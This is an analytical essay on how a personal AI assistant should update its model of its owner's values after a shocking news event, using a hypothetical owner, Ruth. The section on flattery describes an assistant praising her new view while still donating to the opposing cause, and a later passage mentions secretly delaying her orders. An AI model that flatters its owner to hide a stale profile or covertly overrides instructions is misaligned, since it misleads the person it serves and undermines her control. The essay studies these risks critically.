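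Some events ought to change people's minds, as the video of George Floyd's murder may have done. An assistant that distrusts whatever its owner says after major news will be slowest to update when she has learned the most. Even if she is making a mistake, she is usually entitled to make it.

### Binding oneself in advance

But people don't always want their present wishes obeyed. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes how people guard against states of mind they expect to regret, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. He includes anger, patriotism and revenge among the passing moods in which one value can crowd out the rest. A person in such a mood may join the foreign legion or tear up her will. In a quiet month, Ruth might well ask her assistant not to take her too seriously in the week after an attack.

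Some people with bipolar disorder want a much stronger kind of protection. A self-binding directive instructs doctors to overrule a patient's refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons 565 people with the condition gave for their views on these directives. Of these people, 82% were in favour, and most of that group said that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% were against, and 40% of them said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Fewer than 6% of the people on the survey's mailing list completed it, so the shares are uncertain, but many people clearly want someone to overrule them in some circumstances.

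Many of them had been through several episodes and knew both states of mind well. But Ruth has never lived through an attack on a city she knows, and being frightened by one isn't an illness. Her fear might distort her judgment, or it might be a reasonable response to a danger she used to underestimate.

The law limits people's power to bind themselves. Schelling points out that nobody can write a will she can't later change, and that a weight-loss clinic can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she made it promise to. The law does often impose a delay, such as a second reading of a bill, which stops impulses that pass before the delay ends. Schelling sees two dangers in stronger constraints. The wrong self may act first, as when a frightened Ruth orders her assistant to ignore her if she ever goes soft on security. People may also change their minds for a good reason. A man who has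 arranged to pay a fine whenever he smokes may learn that he is dying of something else and might as well enjoy a cigarette.

*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) asks how the shipmates knew whether to trust the Ulysses who asked to be tied to the mast or the one who later asked to be released. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) argues that an earlier instruction may override a later one only if it better expresses the values the person still has. This fits Ulysses, who never stopped wanting to get home. It helps less with Ruth, because her assistant doesn't know whether she still has her old values.

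How long a change lasts also matters. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows he will want thirty once he logs on. Most of us side with his earlier self, perhaps because the new preference disappears as soon as he logs off. We don't feel the same about someone who becomes a parent and comes to care more about the child than about old friends. A rule that always held people to their earlier plans would give too much power to what Pettigrew calls "the dead hand of the past." Ruth's fear may pass when the coverage ends, or the attack may have changed her permanently.

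Her authority is strongest over things she has decided. If she tells the assistant to stop the $40, a delay overrules her unless she agreed to it beforehand, and a delay that the company chose without telling her isn't self-binding. But she only stated an opinion, and one remark two days after an attack is weak evidence of what she values now. A cautious guess about her donations may therefore be the best estimate of her current values, and doesn't necessarily favour her past ones. This defence gets weaker each time she repeats her view over the following months, and an assistant that still hasn't changed its guess by then is ignoring what she has told it.

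### How far behind a slow profile falls

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models what happens when personal assistants learn slowly in a changing world. Each assistant keeps its value profile as an exponential moving average:

*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*)

*V*(*t*) stands for the owner's values at step *t*, and *M*(*t*) for the profile. Each update closes a fraction λ, the learning rate, of the gap between the profile and the latest observation. If λ is 1, the assistant copies the latest observation, and if λ is 0, the profile never changes. With a λ of 0.1, the latest observation counts for 10% of the new profile, the one before it for 9% and the one before that for 8.1%.

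Suppose Ruth moves from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale of support for surveillance and stays there. The assistant updates her profile once a month, just before it sends the $40, and switches to a new charity once the profile passes 3. With a λ of 0.1, the profile rises to 2.2, then 2.38, and passes 3 at the seventh update. By then six payments, or $240, have gone to a group she no longer supports. With a λ of 0.5, the old charity gets one payment, and with a λ of 0.02, it gets 34, or $1,360.

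The profile does eventually catch up with a single change like this one. It never catches up with someone who keeps changing. Say that Ruth's views drift by *v* each month, and call the gap between her and the profile *d*. Her drift widens the gap by *v* a month, and the update closes λ*d* of it. The gap stops growing when the two are equal:

λ*d* = *v*, so *d* = *v*/λ

If she drifts by 0.02 points a month, the gap settles at 0.2 points when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.02, it settles at a full point, which is the difference between opposing cameras and being undecided. The profile ends up 1/λ updates out of date. With monthly updates, that is ten months for a λ of 0.1 and a little over four years for a λ of 0.02.

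### When the profile pulls on its owner

So far, the only problem with a slowly updated profile has been that the assistant acts wrongly. In the DeepMind model, it also slows changes in the owner's own values, because the assistant influences her. At each step, her values move toward the profile by a share α of the gap between them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures the assistant's influence on its owner. For Ruth, that influence could come from the morning news and the way the assistant explains events.

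The model also contains an environment, which is the set of values that currently works best in a particular society. It can drift slowly or jump. People learn from it, closing a share *w* of the gap between their values and the environment at each step. Friends and small random fluctuations also affect their values.

If the environment drifts steadily by *v* a step, the profile trails the owner by *v*/λ, so the assistant pulls her back by α*v*/λ each time. To keep pace, she has to make up that loss as well as the drift itself, which means that *w* times her distance from the environment must equal *v* + α*v*/λ. Her distance is therefore

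(*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

The paper's default settings are 0.1 for both α and λ and 0.05 for *w*. If the environment moves by 0.002 a step, an owner without an assistant stays 0.04 behind it, and one with an assistant stays 0.08 behind. Either raising α to 0.5 or lowering λ to 0.02 increases the second distance to 0.24.

The distance grows further if the owner learns about the world through her assistant. In an extension of the model, she learns partly from her old profile rather than the environment. If half of what she learns comes from the profile, the default distance of 0.08 rises to 0.18. Ruth's twelve morning stories could have this effect if the assistant chose them to suit the person she was last year.

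In another extension, the environment partly follows what people value, as laws and customs do. Profiles that update slowly then hold back society as well as their owners. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

### What happened after a shock

The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of owners and assistants to study sudden change. Each owner's values were a list of 60 numbers, 40 for matters that concern everyone and 20 for local matters. At some point the best values for the environment jumped by 0.8 units in a random direction. The researchers counted the steps until the average owner was doing 90% as well as before the jump.

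Recovery took longer as α rose. When the researchers varied both α and λ, the delay grew most sharply where assistants had a lot of influence (α above 0.25) and an outdated idea of their owners (λ below 0.1). Raising λ removed much of the delay.

A separate run used a larger jump of 1.5 units and followed owners for another 120 steps. Owners recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5 they remained poorly matched to the environment and still kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, a term from the philosopher William MacAskill. People keep outdated values because their assistants keep leading them back to those values.

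"Lock-in" may be too strong a word for the basic model, since the paper also proves that owners in it always eventually recover from a single jump. Recovery can be slow, though. With the default *w* and λ, the same equations imply that an owner with an α of 0.5 would still have a little over a third of the gap left after 120 steps, compared with about 6% for an owner with an α of 0.1.

### How flattery hides a stale profile

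An owner who notices that her assistant is out of date can correct it or stop using it. In the model, the chance that she uses it falls as the distance *d* between her values and the profile grows:

chance of use = exp(−γ(1 − *s*)*d*²)

Here γ measures how sensitive she is to a mismatch, and *s* measures how much of it flattery hides. With the paper's default γ of 5 and a distance of 0.5, she uses an honest assistant 29% of the time. She uses a flattering assistant 78% of the time if *s* is 0.8, although the profile is just as wrong.

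Ruth's assistant could tell her that her new position is thoughtful and well argued, then send another $40 the same evening to the people campaigning against it. She would have no reason to check where her money was going. Flattery can have this effect even when it isn't deliberate. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, memory made some models more agreeable.

Even an honest assistant can leave its owner in what the paper calls a trust trap. She judges the assistant by how well it matches her, so she stays satisfied if both are out of date in the same way.

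### Would the same thing happen after an attack?

The model makes slow updating look worse than it would be after many news events. Every jump in the model permanently changes which values are best, so adapting is always right and only its speed matters. No jump results from false evidence, such as forged police logs. The assistant in the model also observes its owner's values directly instead of inferring them from remarks. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that an attachment to older values might protect people when a society begins to erode human rights.

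A slow profile delayed recovery in the simulations, but changing one assumption makes it speed recovery up. Suppose the attack frightens Ruth from 2 to 4, but 2 is still the best position for her and the profile still has her at 2. With the default settings, her own learning closes 5% of the gap in the first step and the pull of the old profile closes another 10%, so she starts to return three times as fast as she would on her own. This doesn't mean the assistant should steer her back, since it can't know in the first week which situation she is in.

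The paper's proposed remedy would also backfire here. In one version of the model, the assistant reduces its influence and learns faster whenever its owner is far from the environment. Doing both works well after a permanent jump, but if the assistant only reduces its influence, its old profile later pulls the owner back. But a frightened Ruth is also far from the environment, so the assistant would learn fastest from her when she was most mistaken. A real assistant can't measure the best values for a society anyway, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make a profile swing back and forth.

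The lag of *v*/λ is still a problem for real assistants because it occurs whatever the reason for the owner's change. Lersch found that people keep changing in small, lasting ways throughout life. An assistant that lowered λ after an attack and left it low would fall behind on ordinary changes unrelated to the news.

Old records also lose value in a model where departures do fade. *Beyond Provenance* (2026), on the economics of AI memory, assumes that a share ρ of whatever sets a person apart carries over from one period to the next. After *k* periods, the personal part of an old record keeps ρ²ᵏ of its original value. If ρ is 0.98 a month, a three-year-old record keeps about 23% of that value. This is probably too pessimistic, since Kiley and Vaisey found that many people have a baseline that stays stable for years, and a record of that baseline would lose value much more slowly. Still,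 the fading of opinions does not justify a profile that never changes.

The finding about α is the most useful one for assistants that handle news. If the assistant has no influence on Ruth, a slow profile can make it do the wrong things for her, but it can't hold back her thinking, however low λ is. An assistant that doubts her new view should be especially careful about using the old profile to choose what she reads. Otherwise it may steer her away from a change she would have kept, then take her return to the old view as proof that it was right to wait.

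Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, and the model's steps don't correspond to days or months, so the limits of 0.25 and 0.1 can't be used as product settings. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that α is small in ordinary chatbot use, though it may not be for an assistant that picks all of its owner's news. If α is small for Ruth too, the main drawback of waiting is what the assistant does in her name in the meantime, such as the $240 and any letters she signs without reading closely.

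## How much should one new observation change the profile?

With a monthly learning rate of 0.1, Ruth's assistant sent $240 to a group she no longer supported. A higher rate would have kept most of that money from the group, but it would also have moved her donations even if her new view had faded by spring. The best rate depends on how much of her change will last, which the assistant can't determine on the day she announces it.

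### Three parts of an answer

Suppose the assistant scores what Ruth says about police surveillance from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A simple model treats her score *t* days after the attack as the sum of a settled part, a passing part and noise:

*y* = *s* + *f* × 0.5^(*t*/*h*) + *e*

Here *s* is her settled level, *f* is the size of the passing part on the first day, and *h* is its half-life. The noise *e* covers everything else, such as a bad mood or an oddly worded question. With a half-life of ten days, 12.5% of the passing part remains after thirty days.

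Ruth usually scores 40, and just after the attack she scores 70. Ignoring noise, her settled level *s* and the passing part *f* must add up to 70. Her score fits a settled level of 46 and a passing part of 24 just as well as it fits a settled level of 70 and no passing part.

A month later, she would score 49 in the first case and 70 in the second. If she scores 49, the assistant has two equations, *s* + *f* = 70 and *s* + 0.125*f* = 49. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.875*f* = 21, so *f* is 24 and *s* is 46.

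The second answer helps only if it comes long enough after the first. Suppose noise typically moves each answer by 5 points. If the assistant hears from Ruth again the next day, its estimate of her settled level will typically be wrong by about 100 points, which makes it useless. The typical error falls to 11 points if the assistant waits ten days, 6 if it waits thirty, and 5 if it waits sixty, so waiting beyond thirty days helps little.

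Statisticians have the same difficulty with sales figures and other series of data. Chen and Liu's *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (1993) describes a widely used method for finding unusual values and sorting them into types, including a level shift, which stays, and a temporary change, which fades. IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, a software manual, warns that the method can't tell which type it has found if the unusual value is the last one in the series. Ruth's latest remark just after an attack is the last value in her series, so the method couldn't tell whether it marks a lasting change or a temporary one.

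### A fast profile and a slow one

We can use the example to compare learning rates. As in the DeepMind model, each update closes a share λ (the learning rate) of the gap between the profile and the latest answer. The profile starts at 40, and the assistant gets one answer a day, with no noise.

In the first case, 6 of the 30 points last and 24 fade. With a λ of 0.3, the profile rises on day 0 from 40 to 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 49. By day 1 Ruth's answer has fallen to 68.4, and the profile rises to 49 + 0.3 × 19.4 = 54.8. The profile peaks at 62.0 on day 5. The next day her answer drops below the profile, and the profile starts to fall. With a λ of 0.03, the profile rises to only 40.9 on day 0. It passes her settled level of 46 on day 9 and peaks at 49.0 on day 30.

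| Day | Ruth's answer if 6 points last | Profile, λ = 0.3 | Profile, λ = 0.03 | Ruth's answer if all 30 last | Profile, λ = 0.3 | Profile, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 40.9 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 44.4 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 46.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 48.5 |
| 30 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| 60 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 65.3 |
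| 90 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |

The next table shows how far the profile rises above Ruth's settled level at its peak, and the day from which it stays within two points of that level.

| λ | Points that last | Peak overshoot | Within two points from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 16.0 | Day 39 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 3.0 | Day 56 |
| 0.3 | 30 | None | Day 7 |
| 0.03 | 30 | None | Day 88 |

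The slow profile overshoots much less, but it takes longer to settle even when most of the change fades. It shifts only a little with Ruth's reaction at first, and then reverses that shift just as slowly.

Adding up the daily distance between the profile and her settled level gives a rough measure of total error. If 6 points last, the total is 344 for the fast profile and 207 for the slow one. If all 30 points last, the totals are 70 and 970. If these are the only two possible cases, the slow profile has the smaller expected error only when the chance that all 30 points last is below about 13%. In Kiley's figures on same-sex marriage, the chance that one person's switch was durable is 14%, so neither rate is clearly better on this measure.

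The slow profile does much better if the assistant only has to make a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the assistant moves Ruth's monthly $40 to the other charity when the profile passes 50. If most of her change fades, the fast profile is above 50 from day 1 to day 28, when a monthly donation could easily fall, while the slow profile never passes 50. If her change lasts, the slow profile passes 50 on day 13, so at most one donation would go to the wrong charity. A λ too slow for tracking her exact position can therefore still be fast enough for choosing between two charities.

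### The Kalman gain

A fixed λ gives every answer the same weight, however reliable it is. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something from noisy measurements, works out a new weight each time. The weight, called the Kalman gain, is

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* measures how unsure the assistant is about Ruth's settled level, and *R* measures how unreliable the new answer is as a guide to that level. Both are variances, so a typical error of 3 points counts as 9. *K* replaces λ. A new answer should count for more when the profile is uncertain and for less when the answer is unreliable.

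Suppose that after three years the profile is typically within 3 points of Ruth's settled level, while a single answer is typically 9 points off. Then *P* is 3² = 9, *R* is 9² = 81, and *K* is 9/(9 + 81) = 0.1.

Many adaptive filters raise the gain after a surprise. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) shows why this can be the right response by deriving how an ideal learner would behave in a world that stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. A big surprise suggests that the world has just changed and old records no longer apply, so the ideal learner gives more weight to what it has just seen. Suppose the attack could have shifted Ruth's settled level by about 10 points. That adds 100 to *P*, and *K* rises from 0.1 to 109/190, or 0.57.

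But her answers now also include a passing reaction to the attack, which makes them a worse guide to her settled level. If that reaction is typically about 20 points, it adds 400 to *R*, and *K* is 109/590, or 0.18. If the attack typically shifts settled views by 5 points instead of 10, *K* falls to 0.07, which is lower than before the attack.

So the assistant should learn more slowly after a surprise if the event has increased its uncertainty about the owner's answers by a larger factor than its uncertainty about the profile. Most of the effects of news coverage, party cues and rallies faded, which suggests that this is common. It is less likely when the event has permanently changed the owner's circumstances or when the danger continues.

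It also stops being true with time. After thirty days, a passing reaction of 20 points has shrunk to 2.5, which adds only about 6 to *R*. If the assistant has used none of Ruth's answers in between, *K* is now 109/196, or 0.56, so the same sentence from her should count about three times as much a month after the attack as on the first day.

People seem to make a similar distinction. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment from *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019). People learned more from surprises in a setting where they signalled lasting change than from equally large surprises in a setting where they were one-offs.

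Unlike ordinary noise, a passing reaction doesn't average out. In the example where 24 points fade, Ruth's first ten daily answers average 63.9, which is 18 points above her settled level, even though the example contains no noise. An assistant that treated those answers as ten independent measurements of her settled level would be very confident in an estimate that was much too high.

The usual remedy is to have the filter track the settled and passing parts separately. It would divide the first 30-point surprise in proportion to the same variances, with about 5.5 points going to the settled part, 20 to the passing part and 4 to noise. The filter would then halve its estimate of the passing part every ten days and correct both estimates whenever Ruth said something new.

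### How election forecasters discount a bounce

Election forecasters already do something like this. American presidential candidates often rise in the polls after their party's convention and then fall back. After the Democratic convention in August 2024, Kamala Harris led Nate Silver's national polling average by 3.8 points, yet his model still gave her only about an even chance of winning. Silver explained, in remarks quoted by Political Wire, that the model predicted a lead of 4 to 4.5 points at the height of her bounce, which would then fade over about three weeks. A 4-point lead would therefore have been mildly disappointing right after the convention but good news two weeks later. Silver (2024) wrote in *There's no “normal” in this election* that his polling average and his forecast had diverged since the convention but would eventually converge.

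Ruth's assistant could do the same by subtracting the part it expects to fade from each answer before updating the profile. With a λ of 0.3, the profile comes within two points of her settled level on day 3 and never overshoots if 24 of the 30 points fade. If all 30 points last, it takes until day 39. Both are faster than the slow profile's 56 and 88 days. The discount shrinks as her reaction is expected to fade, whereas a low λ also slows the profile's response to everything Ruth says later, including things unrelated to the attack.

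The method depends on the expected bounce happening when predicted. Good Morning America's *Harris got a polling bounce before her convention, not after* (2024) describes a case where the bounce came early. The excitement came when Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, a few weeks before the convention. A model that marked her down in late August was correcting for a rise that had already taken place. The assistant would make the same mistake if it discounted Ruth's support for surveillance after an attack that had not frightened her.

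### How long detection takes

A change-point detector is a program that reports when the usual level of a series of numbers has shifted. An ordinary one would react to Ruth's first answer because 70 is far from 40, but it would react the same way to a change that was about to fade. The assistant needs a detector that compares a lasting jump with a fading one, but both would produce the same answer on day 0 and nearly the same answer on day 1.

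Suppose each answer is typically off by 10 points, the half-life is ten days, and the assistant thinks the two cases in the example equally likely. If it wants odds of 20 to 1 before it decides between them, it typically needs ten days with one answer a day, three weeks with one a week, and two months with one a month. With a half-life of thirty days, it needs about twenty days of daily answers.

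Starting out sceptical makes little difference. If the assistant initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the whole change will last, it typically needs twelve days of daily answers, instead of ten, to become convinced that the change has lasted. It needs about a week to become convinced that the change hasn't.

These delays are probably too short. The calculation treats the errors in Ruth's daily answers as independent, but Nepaul and Stern's results suggest that errors on nearby days are related. It also relies on daily answers, and few people would want to discuss police cameras with an assistant every day. For an owner who mentions the subject once or twice a month, a delay of one to two months is more realistic.

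Shinohara and colleagues designed a filter that delays attributing a large surprise to either a wrong estimate or unreliable observations. It increases the uncertainty assigned to both, but holds back part of this adjustment until the next observation. If that observation is also surprising, the filter learns faster. If it looks normal, the filter drops the adjustment.

In simulations that mixed lasting changes with one-off outliers, no tested setting of a standard adaptive Kalman filter beat this model at both following changes and staying steady after outliers. Another model, which had advance information about the task, followed changes better than this model but was less steady after outliers.

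The simulated outliers were brief, but Ruth's reaction to an attack would still be there the next day. With daily answers, this filter would probably treat her second remark as evidence of a permanent change. It could work well if the assistant waited a month before counting a second answer.

### How the research systems of 2026 handle change

Recent research on personal assistants mostly concerns tastes and working habits, such as a favourite drink or a preferred coding style, but it still shows how developers currently decide how much one remark should count.

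*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) presents PAHF, a system that gives a correction its full weight at once. If an instruction is ambiguous and its memory holds nothing relevant, the assistant asks a question before acting. If the user objects to what it does, it rewrites the relevant note. When a user says "Actually, I like Sprite most now," the assistant replaces Coke with Sprite in its memory. If the user says nothing, the memory doesn't change. In the terms used here, λ is close to 1 for a correction and 0 for silence.

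Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The assistant first learned each user's preferences. The researchers then replaced these preferences with a new set, let the assistant learn again, and tested it without further feedback.

| Version | Household tasks done correctly after the change | Shopping tasks done correctly after the change |
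|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting, learns nothing from corrections | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections, never asks | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, which does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the version that could only ask beforehand did worse than one with no memory, because it treated its outdated notes as reliable and so didn't ask. This is good evidence against a profile that never changes, but weaker evidence for updating at once, because the simulated users' new preferences were permanent and their corrections were accurate. Liang and colleagues also prove that an assistant which updates after its first mistake makes only about one mistake per change of preference. But a passing reaction counts as two changes, one in each direction, and the proof assumes that the user notices and corrects the mistake both times, whereas Ruth might not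 notice a donation.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, which comes closer to the split between settled and passing parts. VARS stores preferences as written notes and uses two lists of numbers to decide which notes to bring up. The long-term list carries over between conversations and never fades. The session list starts from zero in each conversation and loses 10% of its strength every turn, so half is gone after about seven turns.

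The assistant updates both lists from the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" count in favour of the notes it has just used, and words such as "redo" count against them. Each message changes the long-term list a fifth as much as the session list. That would make Ruth's long-term list change more slowly after an attack, but it wouldn't distinguish fear from conviction. If she talked about the attack every day for a month, each conversation would add to the long-term list, and nothing would fade from it afterwards.

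VARS completed 55.2% of maths and coding sessions with 60 simulated users, compared with 54.4% for a system that writes a summary after each session. That difference could easily be chance. Users wrote about 7% less with VARS and fewer sessions ran out of turns, so it did save them some effort. The users' preferences stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the two lists can handle a change.

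*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant keeps a consistent picture of a user as conversations accumulate. It contains more than 800 conversations, called "events", for ten simulated users. They cover everyday subjects such as films and flights, and the users' preferences first appear in them and later become more detailed. The assistant has to help with a task at three points: before the relevant conversations, right after them, and at the end, after many unrelated ones.

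Every memory system answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly at the end than just after the relevant conversations. Retrieval quality dropped especially sharply for two of them, Mem0 and Memobase, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bias toward recent input. The best system, MemOS, answered 81% of the questions on single subjects correctly. The same language model scored 78% when it read the entire history, almost fifty times as much text. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

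PERMA counts any loss between the second and third points as a failure. That makes sense for a taste in films, but an assistant might be right to have forgotten half of Ruth's reaction by the third point.

### Quarantine and outdated preferences

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) comes closest to damping in the sense used here. It sorts preferences into stable, contextual and transient layers. The assistant's confidence in an entry fades unless something confirms it, with base half-lives of about 69, 7 and 1.4 days respectively. One remark can't overwrite a stable entry. The system can also quarantine a doubtful claim so that it doesn't affect any answer, then delete it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it.

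The results show that a short delay can prevent many mistaken updates. A simple memory that favours recent statements had an average lag of 2.8, presumably in turns of conversation, before it adapted to a real change, and it accepted 41% of the sarcastic remarks, typing errors and other weak signals that it should have ignored. CAPTURE had a lag of 3.4 and accepted 9% of them. It followed real changes almost as often, at 83.5% compared with 85.7% for the simple memory.

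But the 14-day limit would suit Ruth badly. With a ten-day half-life, 38% of her passing reaction would remain after 14 days. The assistant could treat the same fear as confirmation if she talked about the attack again in the second week, and it would delete a view she might hold for life if she didn't mention it.

Damping updates also risks slowing an assistant that already updates too slowly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on six months of simulated conversations in which life events changed what users wanted. The users mentioned the events but didn't state their new preferences. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and their wrong answers favoured the outdated preference more often than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's by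 11. An assistant built on such models may react strongly to what Ruth declares after an attack and miss a slower change that she never states.

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. One follow-up rating can't show how many of those changes lasted, and the experiences were personal and planned, unlike a terrorist attack.

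None of these five projects tests how an assistant should respond to public news. A developer setting λ for the week after an attack would find no benchmark to check it against.

### Average half-lives and silent owners

Even a well-measured half-life would describe a population rather than Ruth in particular. Suppose scores rise from 40 to 70 after an event, and an average of 6 of those 30 points last because one person in five keeps the whole increase and the others keep none of it. Ruth's score would then settle at either 40 or 70, so a profile that settles at 46 would be wrong for her and for everyone else.

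Assuming the wrong half-life also distorts the estimate. Suppose the passing part of Ruth's score starts at 24 points and has a half-life of thirty days, but her assistant assumes ten. After thirty days she scores 58, and the two equations from the start of this section put her settled level at 56 instead of the true 46. If the assistant instead discounts her answers as an election forecaster would, the error peaks around day 24, when the discounted answers are 9 points too high.

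A third answer can reveal the mistake. After sixty days she scores 52, while the assistant expected about 56.5. With three equally spaced answers, the assistant could also work out her personal half-life, since 70, 58 and 52 fit only a settled level of 46 and a half-life of thirty days. But this calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the middle answer had been 59 instead of 58, it would have put her settled level just below 40.

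Often Ruth doesn't mention the subject again, so there is no second answer. The research systems handle this silence differently. PAHF leaves its notes unchanged, CAPTURE lowers its confidence in them, and VARS treats a user who carries on without complaint as satisfied. Ruth's silence doesn't show that she has gone back to her old view, because people stop talking about an attack when the news coverage stops, whether or not they have changed their minds.

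Suppose the assistant thinks Ruth is equally likely to have kept or dropped her new view. If she would mention surveillance in one week out of ten either way, four weeks without a mention leave the chance that she has dropped the view at 50%. If she would mention surveillance in two weeks out of ten if she still held the view, and in one out of ten if she didn't, the same four weeks raise that chance only to 62%.

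During a long silence, the assistant can shrink its estimate of the passing part, because that follows from the model, but it shouldn't count the silence as a new answer of 40. Its estimate of her settled level should stay where her last answers left it and become less certain over the months.

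## What should the AI do between the event and the update?

Ruth's assistant may need a month or two to find out whether her new view of police surveillance will last. Her next $40 donation is due before then, and Congress could vote on the surveillance bill within days. So the assistant has to decide what to write down now and how to act until it knows more.

In one sensible procedure, the assistant updates its facts at once, records Ruth's new opinion with the date and context, marks the entry as provisional, asks her again later in neutral words, and changes her standing profile only if she confirms the opinion. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but lawmakers have long imposed similar delays on purchases, constitutional amendments and some medical decisions, and there is evidence on how those delays work.

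### From a remark to a confirmed entry

The assistant should update facts first because it gains nothing by waiting. If the station is closed, Ruth needs another way to get to work that morning. Early reports can be wrong, so the assistant should store the source with each fact. If the police logs turn out to be forged, it can find every entry that relied on them and tell Ruth the same day.

It then records what she said, in her own words where possible: "On 12 January, two days after the attack, she said she favours far wider police surveillance. She brought it up herself and mentioned that the attackers met in places without cameras." This note stays accurate even if she changes her mind next week.

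Ruth's reasons belong in the entry because the assistant may have to argue for her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes an AI that reaches the same decision as a person from one that appeals to the same values. Appealing to the same values mattered most when people wanted advice, but neither kind of agreement alone was enough to make them willing to delegate. If the assistant wrote a letter backing the bill because order matters more than freedom, it would state Ruth's position correctly but attribute to her a reason she never gave.

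While the entry is provisional, the assistant uses it when she talks about surveillance, so it doesn't quote her old opinion to her. It doesn't extend the entry to other subjects, such as cameras in schools. The entry shouldn't expire just because she doesn't mention surveillance again.

When most of the coverage has ended, the assistant asks her again. If she still favours wider surveillance, it shows her the exact change it proposes, and she accepts, edits or rejects it. Any change she confirms records an opinion about surveillance, so before writing anything general about security and privacy, the assistant should ask about a few unrelated cases and let her judge whether the general statement fits.

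The weakness of this last step is that people change in ways they never announce. An assistant that asked only after major events would miss most of these changes. Reviewing the whole profile once a year, regardless of the news, would catch some of them.

### How to act in the meantime

If Ruth has told the assistant what to do, the assistant should follow her present view. If she has only stated an opinion, it should look for an action she could accept under either view, and ask her if it can't find one.

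The assistant can ask Ruth whether to continue, pause or redirect the $40 payment, and hold the money if she doesn't answer in time. Suppose that $40 sent to the wrong group is wasted, while paying the right group a month late costs about $2 in usefulness. If there is a 14% chance that she keeps her new view, as in Kiley's figures on same-sex marriage, continuing wastes $5.60 on average and switching wastes $34.40. Holding costs $2, so it is the best choice unless the assistant is more than 95% sure whether her new view will last. It can't hold the money forever, so if she still hasn't answered after a month or two, it could divide the $40 among her other charities, which she has given no sign of doubting.

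A vote in three days is harder, because the letter has to be sent before then and she can't take it back. The assistant should tell her about the vote and ask whether she wants to write, and on which side. If she doesn't reply, it should send nothing. She might later regret not writing, but a letter in her name for the wrong side would probably be worse.

The assistant's selection of morning news can influence the answer she gives a month later, even though changing it seems like the smallest and most reversible of these acts. The assistant should therefore choose stories about the attack and the bill by their importance, not by how well they fit either view.

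| Act | Ruth has only stated her opinion | Ruth has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stories about the attack | Choose by importance | Follow her request |
| The monthly $40 | Ask, and hold the money if she doesn't answer | Redirect it that day |
| A letter before the vote | Ask which side, and send nothing without an answer | Draft it for her to review and send |
| A five-year pledge to a campaign | Don't make it | Tell her she can't cancel it, offer to wait a few days, and make it if she declines |

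### When a delay becomes paternalism

The assistant can reasonably wait for better evidence when Ruth has only made a remark. If she says "stop the $40" and the assistant delays for her own good without her agreement, it is being paternalistic, even if she is grateful later.

The AI can fairly warn its owner once before she does something she can't undo, but asking her a third time whether she is sure is obstruction. Secretly delaying her action is worse, because she can't object to a delay she doesn't know about.

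However, an instruction covers only what it states. If Ruth redirects the $40, she hasn't also asked for different news. If she orders the assistant to put safety ahead of privacy in everything, it should start that day, but it can reasonably ask a month later whether she wants to keep the order.

### What happens when buyers can change their minds

A cooling-off period gives a buyer a few days to cancel a purchase. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission introduced a three-day period for door-to-door sales in the early 1970s, mainly to protect people from salespeople who came into their homes and wouldn't leave.

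Few buyers seem to use their right to cancel. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, reports a survey of 155 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, that gave customers written notice of this right. Of these businesses, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and nearly three quarters said that 2% or fewer did. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers found nobody who had used the door-to-door rule.

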